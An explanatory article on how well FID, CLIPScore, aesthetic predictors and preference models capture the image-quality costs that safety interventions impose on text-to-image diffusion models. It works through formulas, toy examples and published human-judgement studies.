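# Can FID, CLIPScore and aesthetic predictors detect the quality cost of safety measures in image generators?

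## Safety interventions in image generators and the scores used to judge them

A text-to-image model turns a written description, the prompt, into an image. People now make 4 billion images a week with OpenAI's tools alone, according to the company's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026). Such models can also produce gore, hate imagery, sexual images and fake photographs of politicians, so developers add safety interventions, meaning any change to the training data, model, prompt or output that aims to prevent harmful images. These interventions also apply to benign prompts, which break no policy, and whatever users lose on those prompts as a result is the quality cost of the intervention.

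Researchers who propose a safety method usually report its effect on image quality with a few automatic scores, three of which are standard. Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) measures how far a set of generated images lies from a set of reference images. CLIPScore measures how well an image fits its prompt, and an aesthetic predictor estimates how attractive people would find it. Some papers add a preference model, which is trained on people's choices between images. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the shared goal of safety methods as suppressing unsafe content while disturbing the model's general performance as little as possible. Researchers customarily use FID and CLIPScore as evidence that general performance has been preserved.

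### How a prompt becomes an image

Most of the generators in the safety literature are diffusion models. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual account of how they work. During training, a program adds noise to real images over many steps until only noise remains, and a neural network learns to reverse the process one step at a time. To make a new image, the program starts from random noise and applies the network repeatedly, removing a little noise with each pass. The example settings for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 dev*, a model whose parameters anyone can download, are 50 passes, or 28 as a faster compromise.

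A second network, the text encoder, converts the prompt's words into vectors. Stable Diffusion, the open model that much academic safety work uses, takes its encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match images with captions from the web. As *SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025) describes, the vectors then reach the layers of the denoising network through cross-attention, which gives each region of the half-finished image its own weighting of the words. An unsafe association anywhere along this path can appear in the picture even when the prompt is harmless.

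On its own the network follows prompts rather loosely, and guidance corrects for this. At each step the network estimates the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the estimate with the prompt, $\epsilon_\varnothing$ is the estimate without it, and $s$ is the guidance scale. At $s=1$ the formula gives $\epsilon_c$. Larger values of $s$ make images follow the prompt more closely and make images for the same prompt more alike.

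### Where safety can act on a request

Suppose someone asks an image generator for "a medic bandaging a boxer's bleeding eyebrow, two spectators behind the ropes". The picture would involve blood and a fight, but sports magazines regularly print pictures like it.

Developers may intervene before anyone types a prompt, by filtering the training data. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes safety classifiers that remove or reduce harmful or sensitive material in the training data, and Black Forest Labs also filtered its pre-training data. If such a filter also removed photographs of ordinary injuries, the model has seen few cut eyebrows and may draw them badly.

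The next intervention is the prompt filter. In OpenAI's system, a language model checks each request against policy before the image model receives it, and a separate monitor checks all the text and images that go into generation. A filter that reacts too strongly to the word "bleeding" will block even benign prompts that contain it, an error called over-refusal.

A gentler option is to rewrite the prompt and let the altered request through. Prompt rewriting also has uses unrelated to safety. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode, introduced in April 2026, that develops a basic prompt into a researched and considered one before generating the final image. The same step can replace "bleeding" with "bruised", or add details about the people in the scene that the user left open. The image model may then perfectly follow a prompt that no longer quite matches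 the user's request.

Safety can also act while the image forms. In its simplest version, safety guidance adds one more term to the formula above:

$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\varnothing + s\,(\epsilon_c - \epsilon_\varnothing) - s_u\,(\epsilon_u - \epsilon_\varnothing)$$

The estimate $\epsilon_u$ comes from a text that names the unwanted content, such as "blood, violence", and $s_u$ sets how strongly the program steers away from it. The model's weights don't change. But the steering affects everything the model associates with that text, which for "violence" could well include boxing gloves. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance* makes a related criticism, that a single text embedding is too coarse to represent the many things a safety policy covers.

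Changing the model itself is more lasting. Concept erasure edits a trained model so that it can no longer depict a chosen concept, and Alam and colleagues sort the methods by where they intervene. Some remap the text vectors before cross-attention (such as RECE, MACE and SPM), some damp the attention response (ESD), and some update the model's parameters so that the edit holds across prompts and guidance settings (AdvUnlearn, STEREO). This stage matters particularly to makers of downloadable models, because anyone who runs the model at home can leave out every external filter. Black Forest Labs (2026) reports that targeted changes after pre-training cut the vulnerabilities of its models by 77 to 98 percent before release. Alam and colleagues found that later fine-tuning on harmless data undoes many published edits. In the boxer example, erasing "blood" might leave a clean eyebrow under the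 bandage, or have some odd effect on the colour of the gloves.

The last safeguard is the output filter, which checks the finished image and withholds it if it appears to break policy. OpenAI tested all its safeguards together on prompts it had written to provoke violations. With the larger of its two Images 2.5 models, 77.0 percent of these prompts ended in a safe image, 21.9 percent in a blocked one, and 1.09 percent in an unsafe image that the user would have seen. Because every prompt was adversarial, the test does not measure how often the safeguards interfere with harmless requests.

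### Four costs

A safety intervention can make images less realistic, with smeared skin or a medic who has six fingers. It can also weaken prompt adherence, so that an image looks fine but no longer shows everything the prompt asked for, including counts, attributes and relations. For example, the image might show only one spectator or put the cut on the medic. Variety can shrink too, so that twenty attempts at one prompt give the same man from the same angle, or the model's output over thousands of different prompts covers a narrower range of scenes. Sometimes the user gets no image at all.

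Prompt filters and output filters cause only the last of these losses, because they don't change the images they let through. Prompt rewriting mostly risks reducing adherence, though it can also increase or reduce variety. Filtered training data, safety guidance and edited weights can each reduce realism, adherence and variety at once. Companies combine these measures, so their users experience the combined effect, whereas a paper on one erasure method measures the effect of that method alone.

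### FID

*GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel et al., 2017) introduced FID to evaluate GANs, an earlier family of image generators.

1. Pass every generated image through Inception-v3, a network that learned to classify photographs, and record the values at its last pooling layer. Each image becomes a list of 2,048 numbers, its features.
2. Compute the mean $m$ and the covariance matrix $C$ of these features over the whole set.
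3. Do the same for the reference set, which gives $m_w$ and $C_w$.
4. Treat both sets as Gaussian distributions and compute the squared distance between them:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m - m_w\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(C + C_w - 2\,(C\,C_w)^{1/2}\right)$$

Lower is better, and zero means that the two sets have identical means and covariances. With a single feature the formula becomes easy to read. The covariance is then just the variance $\sigma^2$, the trace term becomes $\sigma^2 + \sigma_w^2 - 2\sigma\sigma_w$, and the whole reduces to

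$$\mathrm{FID} = (m - m_w)^2 + (\sigma - \sigma_w)^2$$

Suppose the feature measures how cluttered a scene is, and that the reference photographs have mean 10 and standard deviation 4. Here are an imaginary model and two imaginary safety interventions on it:

| Generated set | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean term | Spread term | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
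| With intervention A | 10 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| With intervention B | 9 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.25 | 3.25 |

Intervention A halves the variety of the images, but FID doesn't change because the average scene has moved closer to the reference too. Intervention B also reduces variety considerably, yet a paper could report it as a small improvement.

*What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (Lee and Kim, 2026) splits the FID of Stable Diffusion 1.5 into contributions from separate directions in feature space. The total was 14.6, and 24 percent of it lay along one direction that runs from crowded scenes to simple pictures of a single subject, with the generated images shifted towards the simple end. Along another direction, a mixture of brightness, weather and indoor or outdoor setting, the averages matched, but the generated images had only 0.56 times the variance of the real ones. Differences in mean and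 in spread therefore both contribute to FID in practice, and the total score doesn't show how much each contributes.

FID can also rise without the images looking worse. Heusel and colleagues showed that the score climbs steadily as one adds noise, blur or black rectangles to photographs of celebrities' faces. It also climbs as one replaces more of the faces with pictures from ImageNet, a general photograph collection, even though those pictures are real photographs too. An intervention that changes what a model tends to depict can therefore raise FID just as one that degrades the rendering can.

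The reference set most often comes from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with short human-written captions. The captions serve as prompts and the photographs as the reference. In *ImageReward*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe and follow the common practice of using 30,000 images at 256 by 256 pixels, with the guidance scale chosen by a search over values from 1.5 to 5. The sample has to be large because a covariance matrix over 2,048 features has about 2.1 million distinct entries, and a few hundred images are too few to estimate them accurately.

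The search over guidance scales also matters. Lee and Kim point out that raising the scale on Stable Diffusion 1.5 improves a preference model's score while steadily worsening FID against COCO. So comparing a model before and after a safety intervention is only informative if the guidance scale stays the same, and Alam and colleagues hold it fixed. Their benchmark then converts FID into a quality score between 0 and 1 by placing each method between the best and the worst in the comparison. A method's score can therefore change when other methods are added, even if its images stay the same. Three methods with FIDs of 16, 18 and 20 would score roughly 1, 0.5 and 0. Adding a fourth with an FID of 60 would raise the score of the method with an FID of 18 to about 0.95.

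### CLIPScore, aesthetic predictors and preference models

FID exists only for sets. The other scores each give a number to a single image, and papers report the average.

Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed their measure to grade captions: given a photograph, does this machine-written sentence describe it? Researchers on image generation turned it around and grade the picture against the sentence. CLIP shrinks the image to 224 by 224 pixels and converts it into a vector $v$, and its text half converts the caption into a vector $c$ of the same length. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two, with negative values set to zero, times a constant:

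$$\text{CLIPScore}(c, v) = w \cdot \max(\cos(c, v),\, 0), \qquad w = 2.5$$

The constant 2.5 only rescales the score. Hessel and colleagues saw raw cosines between about 0 and 0.4, and multiplying by 2.5 stretches that range to run from 0 to 1. *Faster Diffusion* (2023) notes that papers with the constant report values around 0.75 and papers without it report values around 0.3 for equivalent results. Some software multiplies the cosine by 100 instead, and Alam and colleagues divide it by the average that Stable Diffusion 3 reaches on the same prompts. A reported drop of 0.02 is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the scale, because it is a twentieth of the usable range on raw cosines but a fiftieth with the constant.

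An aesthetic predictor is simpler still. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) predicts how people would answer the question "How much do you like this image on a scale from 1 to 10?" It takes the CLIP vector $v$ of an image and computes a weighted sum of its entries plus a constant, $a(v) = \beta \cdot v + b$, without using the prompt. The second version learned its weights from 176,000 ratings of AI-generated images, 15,000 rated logos and 250,000 rated photographs from a photography contest site. Schuhmann also tried larger networks, some of which predicted the ratings slightly better, but kept the linear version because its rankings looked best to him and his colleagues. The first Stable Diffusion was trained on images that this predictor had scored at 5 or more, so a paper that grades Stable Diffusion's output with the same predictor is using a score that also helped select the model's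 training images.

Preference models take in both the image and the prompt. Su, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, give the general form. A model $r(x, c)$ assigns a number to image $x$ for prompt $c$, and the probability that a person prefers image $x_1$ to image $x_2$ depends on the gap between the two numbers:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(x_1, c) - r(x_2, c)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

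If two images have equal scores, people are equally likely to choose either one. They choose the higher-scoring image 73 percent of the time when the gap is 1, and 88 percent when it is 2. Training adjusts $r$ to make the choices people made as probable as possible. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues took 8,878 prompts from real users, each with four to nine images. Annotators rated every image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the images, which yielded 136,892 comparisons. PickScore and the HPS series are trained on other collections of human choices, with HPSv3 using more than a million pairs.

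The training formula uses only the differences between scores for images generated from the same prompt, so adding any constant to all the scores for a given prompt would not change how well the model fits its training data. Average scores therefore have no natural zero, and a negative average has no special meaning. On real users' prompts, Xu and colleagues' six generators averaged between −1.24 and 0.26. A before-and-after comparison is sound as long as it uses the same prompts.

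The harmlessness ratings also call for some caution, because if annotators ranked offensive pictures lower, ImageReward may have learned to do the same. Part of any gain in its score after a safety intervention could then come from the removal of offensive content. This should matter little on strictly benign prompts. Su and colleagues raise a broader problem with the training data. The two images in a pair usually differ in style, defects and correctness at once, so a preference model can predict people's choices fairly well from looks alone.

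### Which costs each score could register

Much of what each score can detect follows from its definition. The table lists what each could detect in principle, but experiments are needed to show how closely the scores agree with people's judgments.

| Cost | FID | CLIPScore | Aesthetic predictor | Preference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less realism | Yes, across a set | Only if things become hard to recognise | Partly, where defects look unattractive | Yes |
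| Worse prompt adherence | Only if the content of the whole set shifts | Yes | No | Yes |
| Less variety | Yes, across prompts | No | No | No |
| No image | No | No | No | No |

One way to test whether a score measures prompt adherence is to generate a thousand images from a thousand COCO captions, then shuffle the captions so that each image is paired with the wrong one. FID and the average aesthetic score do not change, because neither uses the captions. CLIPScore and the preference models' scores should fall sharply.

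Averages of single-image scores don't measure variety. A model that returns the same good picture every time it gets a prompt will score as high as one that can produce a hundred equally good pictures for that prompt. FID includes a spread term, which responds when the whole set of images becomes less varied. But an evaluator who generates only one image per caption can't tell whether twenty attempts at the same caption would look alike. Users would notice this sameness when they regenerate an image, yet it can leave FID on COCO captions unchanged.

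When a safety measure rewrites the user's prompt, the evaluator must choose which version to score the image against. If "bleeding" was changed to "bruised", an image of a bruised boxer fits the rewritten prompt very well and the user's prompt less well, so its CLIPScore depends on which prompt is used. Preference models have the same problem, and their scores for different prompts also lack a common zero point, so they can't be compared directly.

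Refusals drop out of the calculation and can even raise the average. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 benign prompts are easy and score a raw CLIPScore of 0.31, while the other 100 involve injuries or medicine and score 0.27, giving an average of 0.306. If a filter refuses those 100 prompts, the average over the remaining images rises to 0.31. If the evaluator counts each refusal as zero instead, the average falls to 0.279. FID can't count refusals this way because a missing image has no features, although a black placeholder left in the set would probably increase the distance. The problem may rarely arise with COCO captions, since descriptions of kitchens, buses and dogs give a safety filter very little to refuse.

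## How well FID matches human judgement

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) tested whether a lower FID means more convincing images by showing images to people. The study covered 41 generators, each trained on one of four photograph collections: CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories), ImageNet, FFHQ (faces) and LSUN-Bedroom. More than 1,000 paid participants gave 207,000 answers. In each trial, a participant saw one image, either generated or from the training photographs, and judged whether it was real or fake. A generator's human error rate is the share of wrong answers, so a higher rate means more convincing images.

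If FID tracked realism, the human error rate would rise steadily as FID fell. Outside CIFAR-10, the simplest of the four collections, Stein and colleagues found no strong correlation between the two, counting a correlation as strong if its coefficient was at least 0.5 and statistically significant. Diffusion models fooled people most often on every collection except the faces, where they did about as well as GANs, even though GANs often had lower FIDs.

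The participants judged only realism, while FID also responds to variety, so Stein and colleagues tested whether greater variety explained the GANs' scores. They measured how varied each ImageNet model's pictures were within each category. GigaGAN's variety was much further from that of the training photographs than most diffusion models' was, yet its FID was better than theirs. They also found that people had not mistaken unusual real photographs for fakes, an error that would have penalised models that produce rare scenes.

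The team then kept the Fréchet distance but replaced Inception with other networks. With DINOv2, which learned from a large, varied image collection without category labels, the distance did correlate with the human error rates. Changing the distance formula while keeping the same network barely altered the rankings, so Inception seems to cause most of the mismatch with human judgement. A DINOv2 distance still responds to lost variety. When the researchers raised the guidance scale of one diffusion model, its images fooled people more often but became more alike, and the distance got worse.

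This evidence applies only indirectly to safety research. None of the 41 generators used text prompts, and the study compared different families of models, whereas a safety paper usually compares a model with an altered copy of itself.

### ImageNet categories

Inception learned to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories, which include many dog breeds but no person or face. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022), in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance*, traced which parts of a generated portrait most influenced FID. These were mostly outside the face, in places where Inception had recognised a seat belt, a bow tie or a mortarboard.

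They then tried to lower FID without improving any pictures. For each of five photograph collections, they used an unchanged StyleGAN2 model, a well-known GAN. In the simpler experiment, they selected generated images so that Inception's top guesses had the same distribution as for the real photographs, and FID fell by 8 to 11 percent. In the stronger one, they generated 250,000 candidates, weighted them to minimise FID, and drew 50,000 images according to those weights. FID fell by 42 to 72 percent. On faces it fell from 5.30 to 1.78, an improvement that ought to be obvious in the pictures, but the samples showed no clear gain. Visible flaws were roughly as common in the images with the highest weights as in those with the lowest. When they recomputed the distance with CLIP features, it fell by only 4 to 11 percent.

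Something similar can happen by accident. Projected FastGAN is a GAN trained with the help of a network pre-trained on ImageNet. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues compared it with StyleGAN2 on faces when the two had roughly equal FIDs and similar variety. Projected FastGAN produced many more distorted faces, and StyleGAN2 scored clearly better on the CLIP-based distance. A preference study by Axel Sauer and his co-authors, who developed the projected method, had already found Projected FastGAN's faces lower in quality and less diverse. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues suspect that the same interference arises when developers use ImageNet-trained classifiers to select training data or steer sampling. Developers do both for safety, so it would help to know what data their classifiers learned from before relying on FID.

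### Small samples

Even two sets of real photographs from the same source have an FID above zero. Take a single feature with standard deviation $\sigma$ and draw two sets of $n$ images from the same distribution. The two sample means will differ slightly by chance, and so will the two sample standard deviations. FID squares these differences, so errors in opposite directions cannot cancel. For a bell-shaped feature the expected result is approximately

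$$\underbrace{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}_{\text{means}} + \underbrace{\frac{\sigma^2}{n}}_{\text{spreads}} = \frac{3\sigma^2}{n}$$

With $\sigma = 4$ this gives 0.48 for 100 images and 0.0048 for 10,000, although the true distance is zero. With Inception's 2,048 features the error is far larger. *What FID Hides* (Chen, 2026) compared real CIFAR-10 photographs with other real CIFAR-10 photographs and found an FID of 24.3 with 2,000 images in each set and 1.99 with 25,000. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) compared CIFAR-10's training and test photographs and found an FID of about 8.1 at 10,000 images. It also proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists.

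Using the same number of images for every model does not solve the problem. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (Chong and Forsyth, 2019) showed that the size of the bias depends on the model, so one model can beat another only because its bias is smaller. The one-feature formula suggests why: part of the bias is proportional to the variance of the generated images, so a less varied model has a smaller bias. One of Chen's results fits this explanation. With 2,500 images per set, FID was 19.50 for unaltered real features and 19.43 after Chen pulled every feature 10 percent closer to the average. A safety intervention that made images slightly more alike could improve FID slightly in the same way.

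Chong and Forsyth address the bias by extrapolating the score to an infinite number of images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) describes the bias as a continuing problem that can change comparisons between models even at practical sample sizes. But the bias can't explain why FID disagreed with people in Stein and colleagues' study. They used 50,000 images per set, and the extrapolated version ranked the models almost identically to standard FID.

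### Different images with the same mean and covariance

FID also uses only the mean and covariance of the features, and very different sets of images can share both, however many images are used. In the example from the previous section, the reference photographs had a mean clutter of 10 and a standard deviation of 4. A model that made half its scenes nearly bare, at 6, and half very crowded, at 14, would have the same mean and standard deviation. Its FID would be zero even if most of the reference photographs were close to 10.

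Chen used an optimisation program to adjust the pixels of 512 small images of random noise until their Inception features had nearly the same mean and covariance as those of a set of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 scored by real photographs that the program had not used. When Chen repeated the test with CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and the real photographs 76.0.

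Using only 512 images per set greatly raised the FID of the held-out photographs. It raised the noise's FID much less, because the program had fitted the noise to the same photographs used for scoring, which no ordinary generator does. The experiment proves that a low FID does not guarantee recognisable images, but it does not show that any published score is wrong in this way.

Chen's tests of graded damage are closer to practice. Chen alters Inception features of real CIFAR-10 photographs mildly or severely, then counts how often FID gives the severe version the worse score, which would happen half the time by chance.

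| Simulated change | Pairs that FID ordered correctly |
|---|---|
| The average features shift | 98% |
| Some images fall where real ones never do | 100% |
| The images lose variety | 27% |
| The images split into clusters, with mean and covariance unchanged | 55% |

The poor result for variety comes from sets of only 200 images. In a larger test, Chen restricted a StyleGAN2 face model step by step to more typical faces, using 5,000 images at each setting. FID against the unrestricted model's output rose from 5.97 to 6.97, then 22.13, then 57.89. FID can therefore detect a large loss of variety if the sample is also large.

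### CMMD

Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking FID*, object to three things: Inception represents the varied content of modern text-to-image models poorly, its features do not follow the Gaussian distribution that FID assumes, and FID needs too many images. Their replacement, CMMD, uses CLIP features and a different distance, the maximum mean discrepancy. For real images $x$ and generated images $y$,

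$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{avg} k(x, x') + \operatorname{avg} k(y, y') - 2 \operatorname{avg} k(x, y), \qquad k(a,b) = e^{-\|a-b\|^2 / 2h^2}$$

The function $k$ measures how similar two images' features are. It equals 1 for identical features and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and the constant $h$ sets how quickly it falls. The formula adds the average similarity between different real images to the average between different generated images, then subtracts twice the average between real and generated images. If both sets come from the same distribution, the terms cancel on average at any sample size, so small sets do not bias the result.

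The kernel distance also reacts to more than the mean and covariance. Jayasumana and colleagues describe a toy test in their supplementary material that compares a round cloud of points, with variance $\sigma^2$ in each direction, to four equal clusters centred at distance $\lambda$ from the middle, one on each arm of a cross. If each cluster has variance $\sigma^2 - \lambda^2/2$, the four together have the same mean and covariance as the cloud, so the Fréchet distance stays at zero however far apart the clusters move. But the kernel distance is zero only when the two distributions are identical.

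*M3-Score* (2026), a paper on generated radiology images, reports that Jayasumana and colleagues found cases in which FID contradicted human raters, missed gradual improvements, or even improved when they distorted the images. CMMD behaved consistently in the same tests. The paper notes one limitation of CMMD, which is that the CLIP network it uses learned from natural images, but this matters little for everyday photographs. Stein and colleagues raise a more relevant concern. They found that CLIP's features concentrate on the few main objects in a picture, presumably because captions seldom describe texture or fine detail. CMMD may therefore be weak at detecting smeared skin or a muddled background. Replacing the network or the distance also does not remove every problem. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that the effect of image quality on the score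 depended on the reference set, even after the researchers replaced Inception with DINOv2 or the Fréchet distance with a kernel distance.

### SDXL and its users

Safety papers mostly study text-to-image models. The best-known case of FID disagreeing with people's judgement of these models is in Stability AI's report on SDXL, the successor to Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. In *SDXL*, Podell, English and colleagues (2023) asked users to pick their favourite among images from four systems. SDXL with an additional refinement step won 48.44 percent of the choices, and SDXL without it won 36.93 percent. Stable Diffusion 1.5 won 7.91 percent and 2.1 won 6.71 percent. But on 10,000 image-caption pairs from COCO, SDXL had the worst FID of the three models, and its CLIPScore was only slightly better than theirs.

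Both results can be right because a lower FID here means a closer resemblance to COCO's everyday snapshots, whereas the users chose the picture they liked best, and SDXL's developers had aimed for attractive images. Podell and colleagues cite an earlier study by Yuval Kirstain and co-authors, which found that better FID scores on COCO tended to go with less visually appealing images. A safety fine-tune that made a model's pictures plainer and more like snapshots could therefore improve its FID even if users liked the pictures less.

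Podell and colleagues still consider FID reasonable for ImageNet models, since Inception was trained on ImageNet. But Stein and colleagues found that even on ImageNet, FID ranked GANs above diffusion models that people judged more realistic.

### Evidence in FID's favour

Some of FID's critics also defend it for certain uses. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues write that a large FID is a quite reliable sign of a failed training run, that the score is highly dependable for tracking a model's progress during training, and that gains from adjusting a model's settings generally correspond to better images. The problems they describe arise when comparing two models with different architectures or training setups. Their defence of FID rests at least partly on conversations with people who had together trained more than 10,000 generators, so it reflects practical experience rather than a controlled experiment.

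A small user study gives FID mild support. *Are Images Indistinguishable to Humans Also Indistinguishable to Classifiers?* (You, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a test in which people tried to tell apart the outputs of two ImageNet diffusion models, U-ViT-H/2 and DiT-XL/2, which had similar FIDs but different designs. People did no better than guessing, as the similar FIDs would suggest, although trained classifiers were right 86 to 99.7 percent of the time.

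The most informative recent evidence comes from Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026). In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, they found a way to train generators to minimise the Fréchet distance directly, using features from Inception, from newer networks such as SigLIP 2 and MAE, or from combinations of networks. To compare the results, they used six networks. For each one, they divided the generated images' distance from the training photographs by that of real validation photographs, then averaged the six ratios. A ratio of 1 means the generated images are as close to the training photographs as the validation photographs are.

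| Images | FID | Average ratio, six networks |
|---|---|---|
| Real validation photographs | 1.68 | 1.00 |
| Original generator | 3.31 | 13.70 |
| Tuned on Inception | 0.81 | 10.81 |
| Tuned on SigLIP 2 | 7.71 | 5.85 |
| Tuned on Inception, SigLIP 2 and MAE | 0.94 | 4.20 |

The generator tuned on Inception alone has the lowest FID, half that of real photographs, but Yang and colleagues found its images worse than those of generators tuned on newer networks, which drew objects with better structure. Tuning a small model from another family on Inception cut its FID from 3.71 to 0.76 but raised its six-network average from 15.65 to 22.48. In both cases, the lower FID was weak evidence of better images.

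The human preference study gives FID more support. In all three model families tested, people preferred the generators tuned on all three networks to the original versions, and the tuned generators also had lower FIDs. But people still chose real photographs more often than images from the strongest tuned generator, even though the generator had the better FID (0.77 against 1.68).

### Predictions for safety interventions

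Researchers who edit a model for safety usually compare it with the unedited original at the same size and settings, which is close to the situation in which Kynkäänniemi and colleagues trust FID. The score should rise clearly if an edit damages the model broadly, for example by leaving noise or blur in most images, because the average features shift. It should also rise if whole kinds of content disappear. Chen removed two of CIFAR-10's ten categories from one set of photographs and tested whether several metrics could detect the change with only 200 images per set. A test using FID succeeded in 93 percent of the trials, more often than any of the alternatives. FID would probably also detect an edit that was meant to erase one concept but removed most pictures of people as well.

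FID should also register a milder shift in content, but the direction of the change could mislead. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cut FID by more than half on four of the five collections only by changing which images entered the set. They chose the images to lower FID, which a safety intervention would not do. Still, an intervention against nudity may well put more clothes on people, including more of the suits and bow ties that Inception recognises. FID could then rise or fall without any change in image quality.

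Rare defects should be much harder to detect. Suppose an edited model matches the reference exactly on our single feature, with mean 10 and standard deviation 4, except that 2 percent of its images contain a broken body that moves the feature by 10. The mean shifts by only 0.2 and the standard deviation grows to about 4.24, so FID is about 0.1. If every image had the defect, FID would be 100. Real models do not match the reference to begin with, so the outcome is less predictable. For the earlier model with mean 8 and an FID of 4, the same 2 percent of broken bodies would lower FID to 3.3 if they pushed the feature up, towards the reference, and raise it to 4.9 if they pushed it down. Inception also has no category for people, so it is doubtful that a hand with six fingers would move its features far.

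Wrong counts and misplaced attributes affect FID even less. FID doesn't use the prompts, so if a user asks for two spectators in each of two pictures and the model draws one in the first and three in the second, the set as a whole may still look right. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also cite earlier research in which FID responded to only one object in pictures with several prominent ones.

An evaluator could try to make rare damage more visible by scoring only the images in which it might occur. If 2,000 of 30,000 images show whole bodies, broken bodies would make up a much larger share of that subset than of the full set. But in Chen's comparison of real photographs, the sampling penalty alone was about 24 at 2,000 images. The penalty would also be smaller for whichever version of the model produces less varied bodies.

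## How well CLIPScore, aesthetic predictors and preference models match human judgement

Agreement between people's judgements and CLIPScore, aesthetic predictors and preference models ranges from nearly perfect to no better than chance, depending on what researchers asked people to judge.

### CLIPScore on captions

Hessel and colleagues designed CLIPScore to grade captions of real photographs, and they tested it on that task. In one test they compared it with 17,000 expert grades, from 1 for a caption unrelated to the photograph to 4 for one without errors. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is the share of caption pairs that the score and the experts put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. CLIPScore reached 0.512, slightly above the best earlier measure (0.501), even though the earlier measures, unlike CLIPScore, could compare each caption with four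 or five written by people. Ignoring ties, this means that the score and the experts agree on the order of about three pairs in four.

Another test compared CLIPScore with choices people had made between pairs of captions. When one caption was wrong for the photograph, CLIPScore gave the higher score to the caption people chose 99.3 percent of the time. When both captions were correct and written by people, it did so 56.5 percent of the time, where chance is 50 percent. Hessel and colleagues also used captions in which other researchers had swapped one noun for a plausible wrong one, such as "bicycle" for "motorcycle". The true caption scored higher in 87.2 percent of pairs, not far below the roughly 92 percent agreement among people on a similar task.

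These results are encouraging for detecting safety edits that make a model draw the wrong object. But the tests used real photographs, and all the mistakes were in the captions. Most of the wrong captions also named different things from the right ones, so it's unclear what happens when the words are the same and only their order is wrong.

### The same words in a different order

Take the prompt "a medic bandages a boxer" and reorder it as "a boxer bandages a medic". A bag-of-words model represents a sentence by the words in it and ignores their order. The simplest kind gives every word a vector and adds the vectors up. Leaving out the articles,

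$$c_1 = e_{\text{medic}} + e_{\text{bandages}} + e_{\text{boxer}}, \qquad c_2 = e_{\text{boxer}} + e_{\text{bandages}} + e_{\text{medic}}$$

The two sums are equal, so any picture has the same cosine with both sentences. CLIP's text encoder does receive the words in order and produces different vectors for the two sentences, but the vectors seem to differ too little, or in the wrong way, for CLIP to match each picture with the right sentence.

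*When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (2022) likens these models to a bag of words. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) describes the earlier research as suggesting that CLIP often links attributes to objects arbitrarily. Its title indicates that the failure arises in comparing a text vector with an image vector, not within either encoder alone. CLIPScore is exposed to this failure because it consists entirely of that comparison.

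Each item in the Winoground benchmark has two images and two captions made of the same words in different orders. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reports that CLIP-style models match the images to the captions only slightly better than chance, and that they are also unreliable on counting and negation. The same weakness affects CLIPScore on generated images. *WeGenBench* (2026) gives the example of a model that swaps the colours of two subjects. CLIPScore stays high because every object and colour in the prompt appears somewhere in the picture.

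*Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) reports that retraining improved on the original CLIP by 21.9 percent on a word-order test and 14.4 percent on relations, but only 5.8 percent on attributes. Hessel and colleagues' CLIPScore uses the original CLIP with fixed weights, so it does not benefit from these gains.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a correct picture of the medic bandaging the boxer has a raw cosine of 0.312 with its prompt, a picture with the roles reversed has 0.310, and a picture with no boxer has 0.270. If a safety edit reverses the roles in a tenth of the images, the average falls by 0.0002. If it drops the boxer from a tenth of them, the average falls by 0.0042, about twenty times as much. Both errors would probably annoy a user, but only the missing boxer has much chance of changing an average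 CLIPScore reported to two or three decimals.

### Whose taste the aesthetic predictor learned

Developers still use the old LAION aesthetic predictor. *Cosmos 3* (2026), NVIDIA's report on a recent model family, uses it to measure general visual appeal. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traces where its ratings came from.

| Training images | Number | Average ratings per image | Raters |
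|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs from online contests, 2002–2012 | 255,530 | 210.1 | Members of an English-language photography site |
| AI-generated images | 146,372 | 1.2 | 294 AI enthusiasts |
| Logos | 26,730 | 1.48 | 18 AI enthusiasts |

Many people judged each photograph, but for most of the other images the "average" rating comes from one person. The 50 most active volunteers gave 87.4 percent of the ratings of AI-generated images. The documentation for those images warns that the raters were mostly Western and tended to prefer fantasy and "nerdy" subjects.

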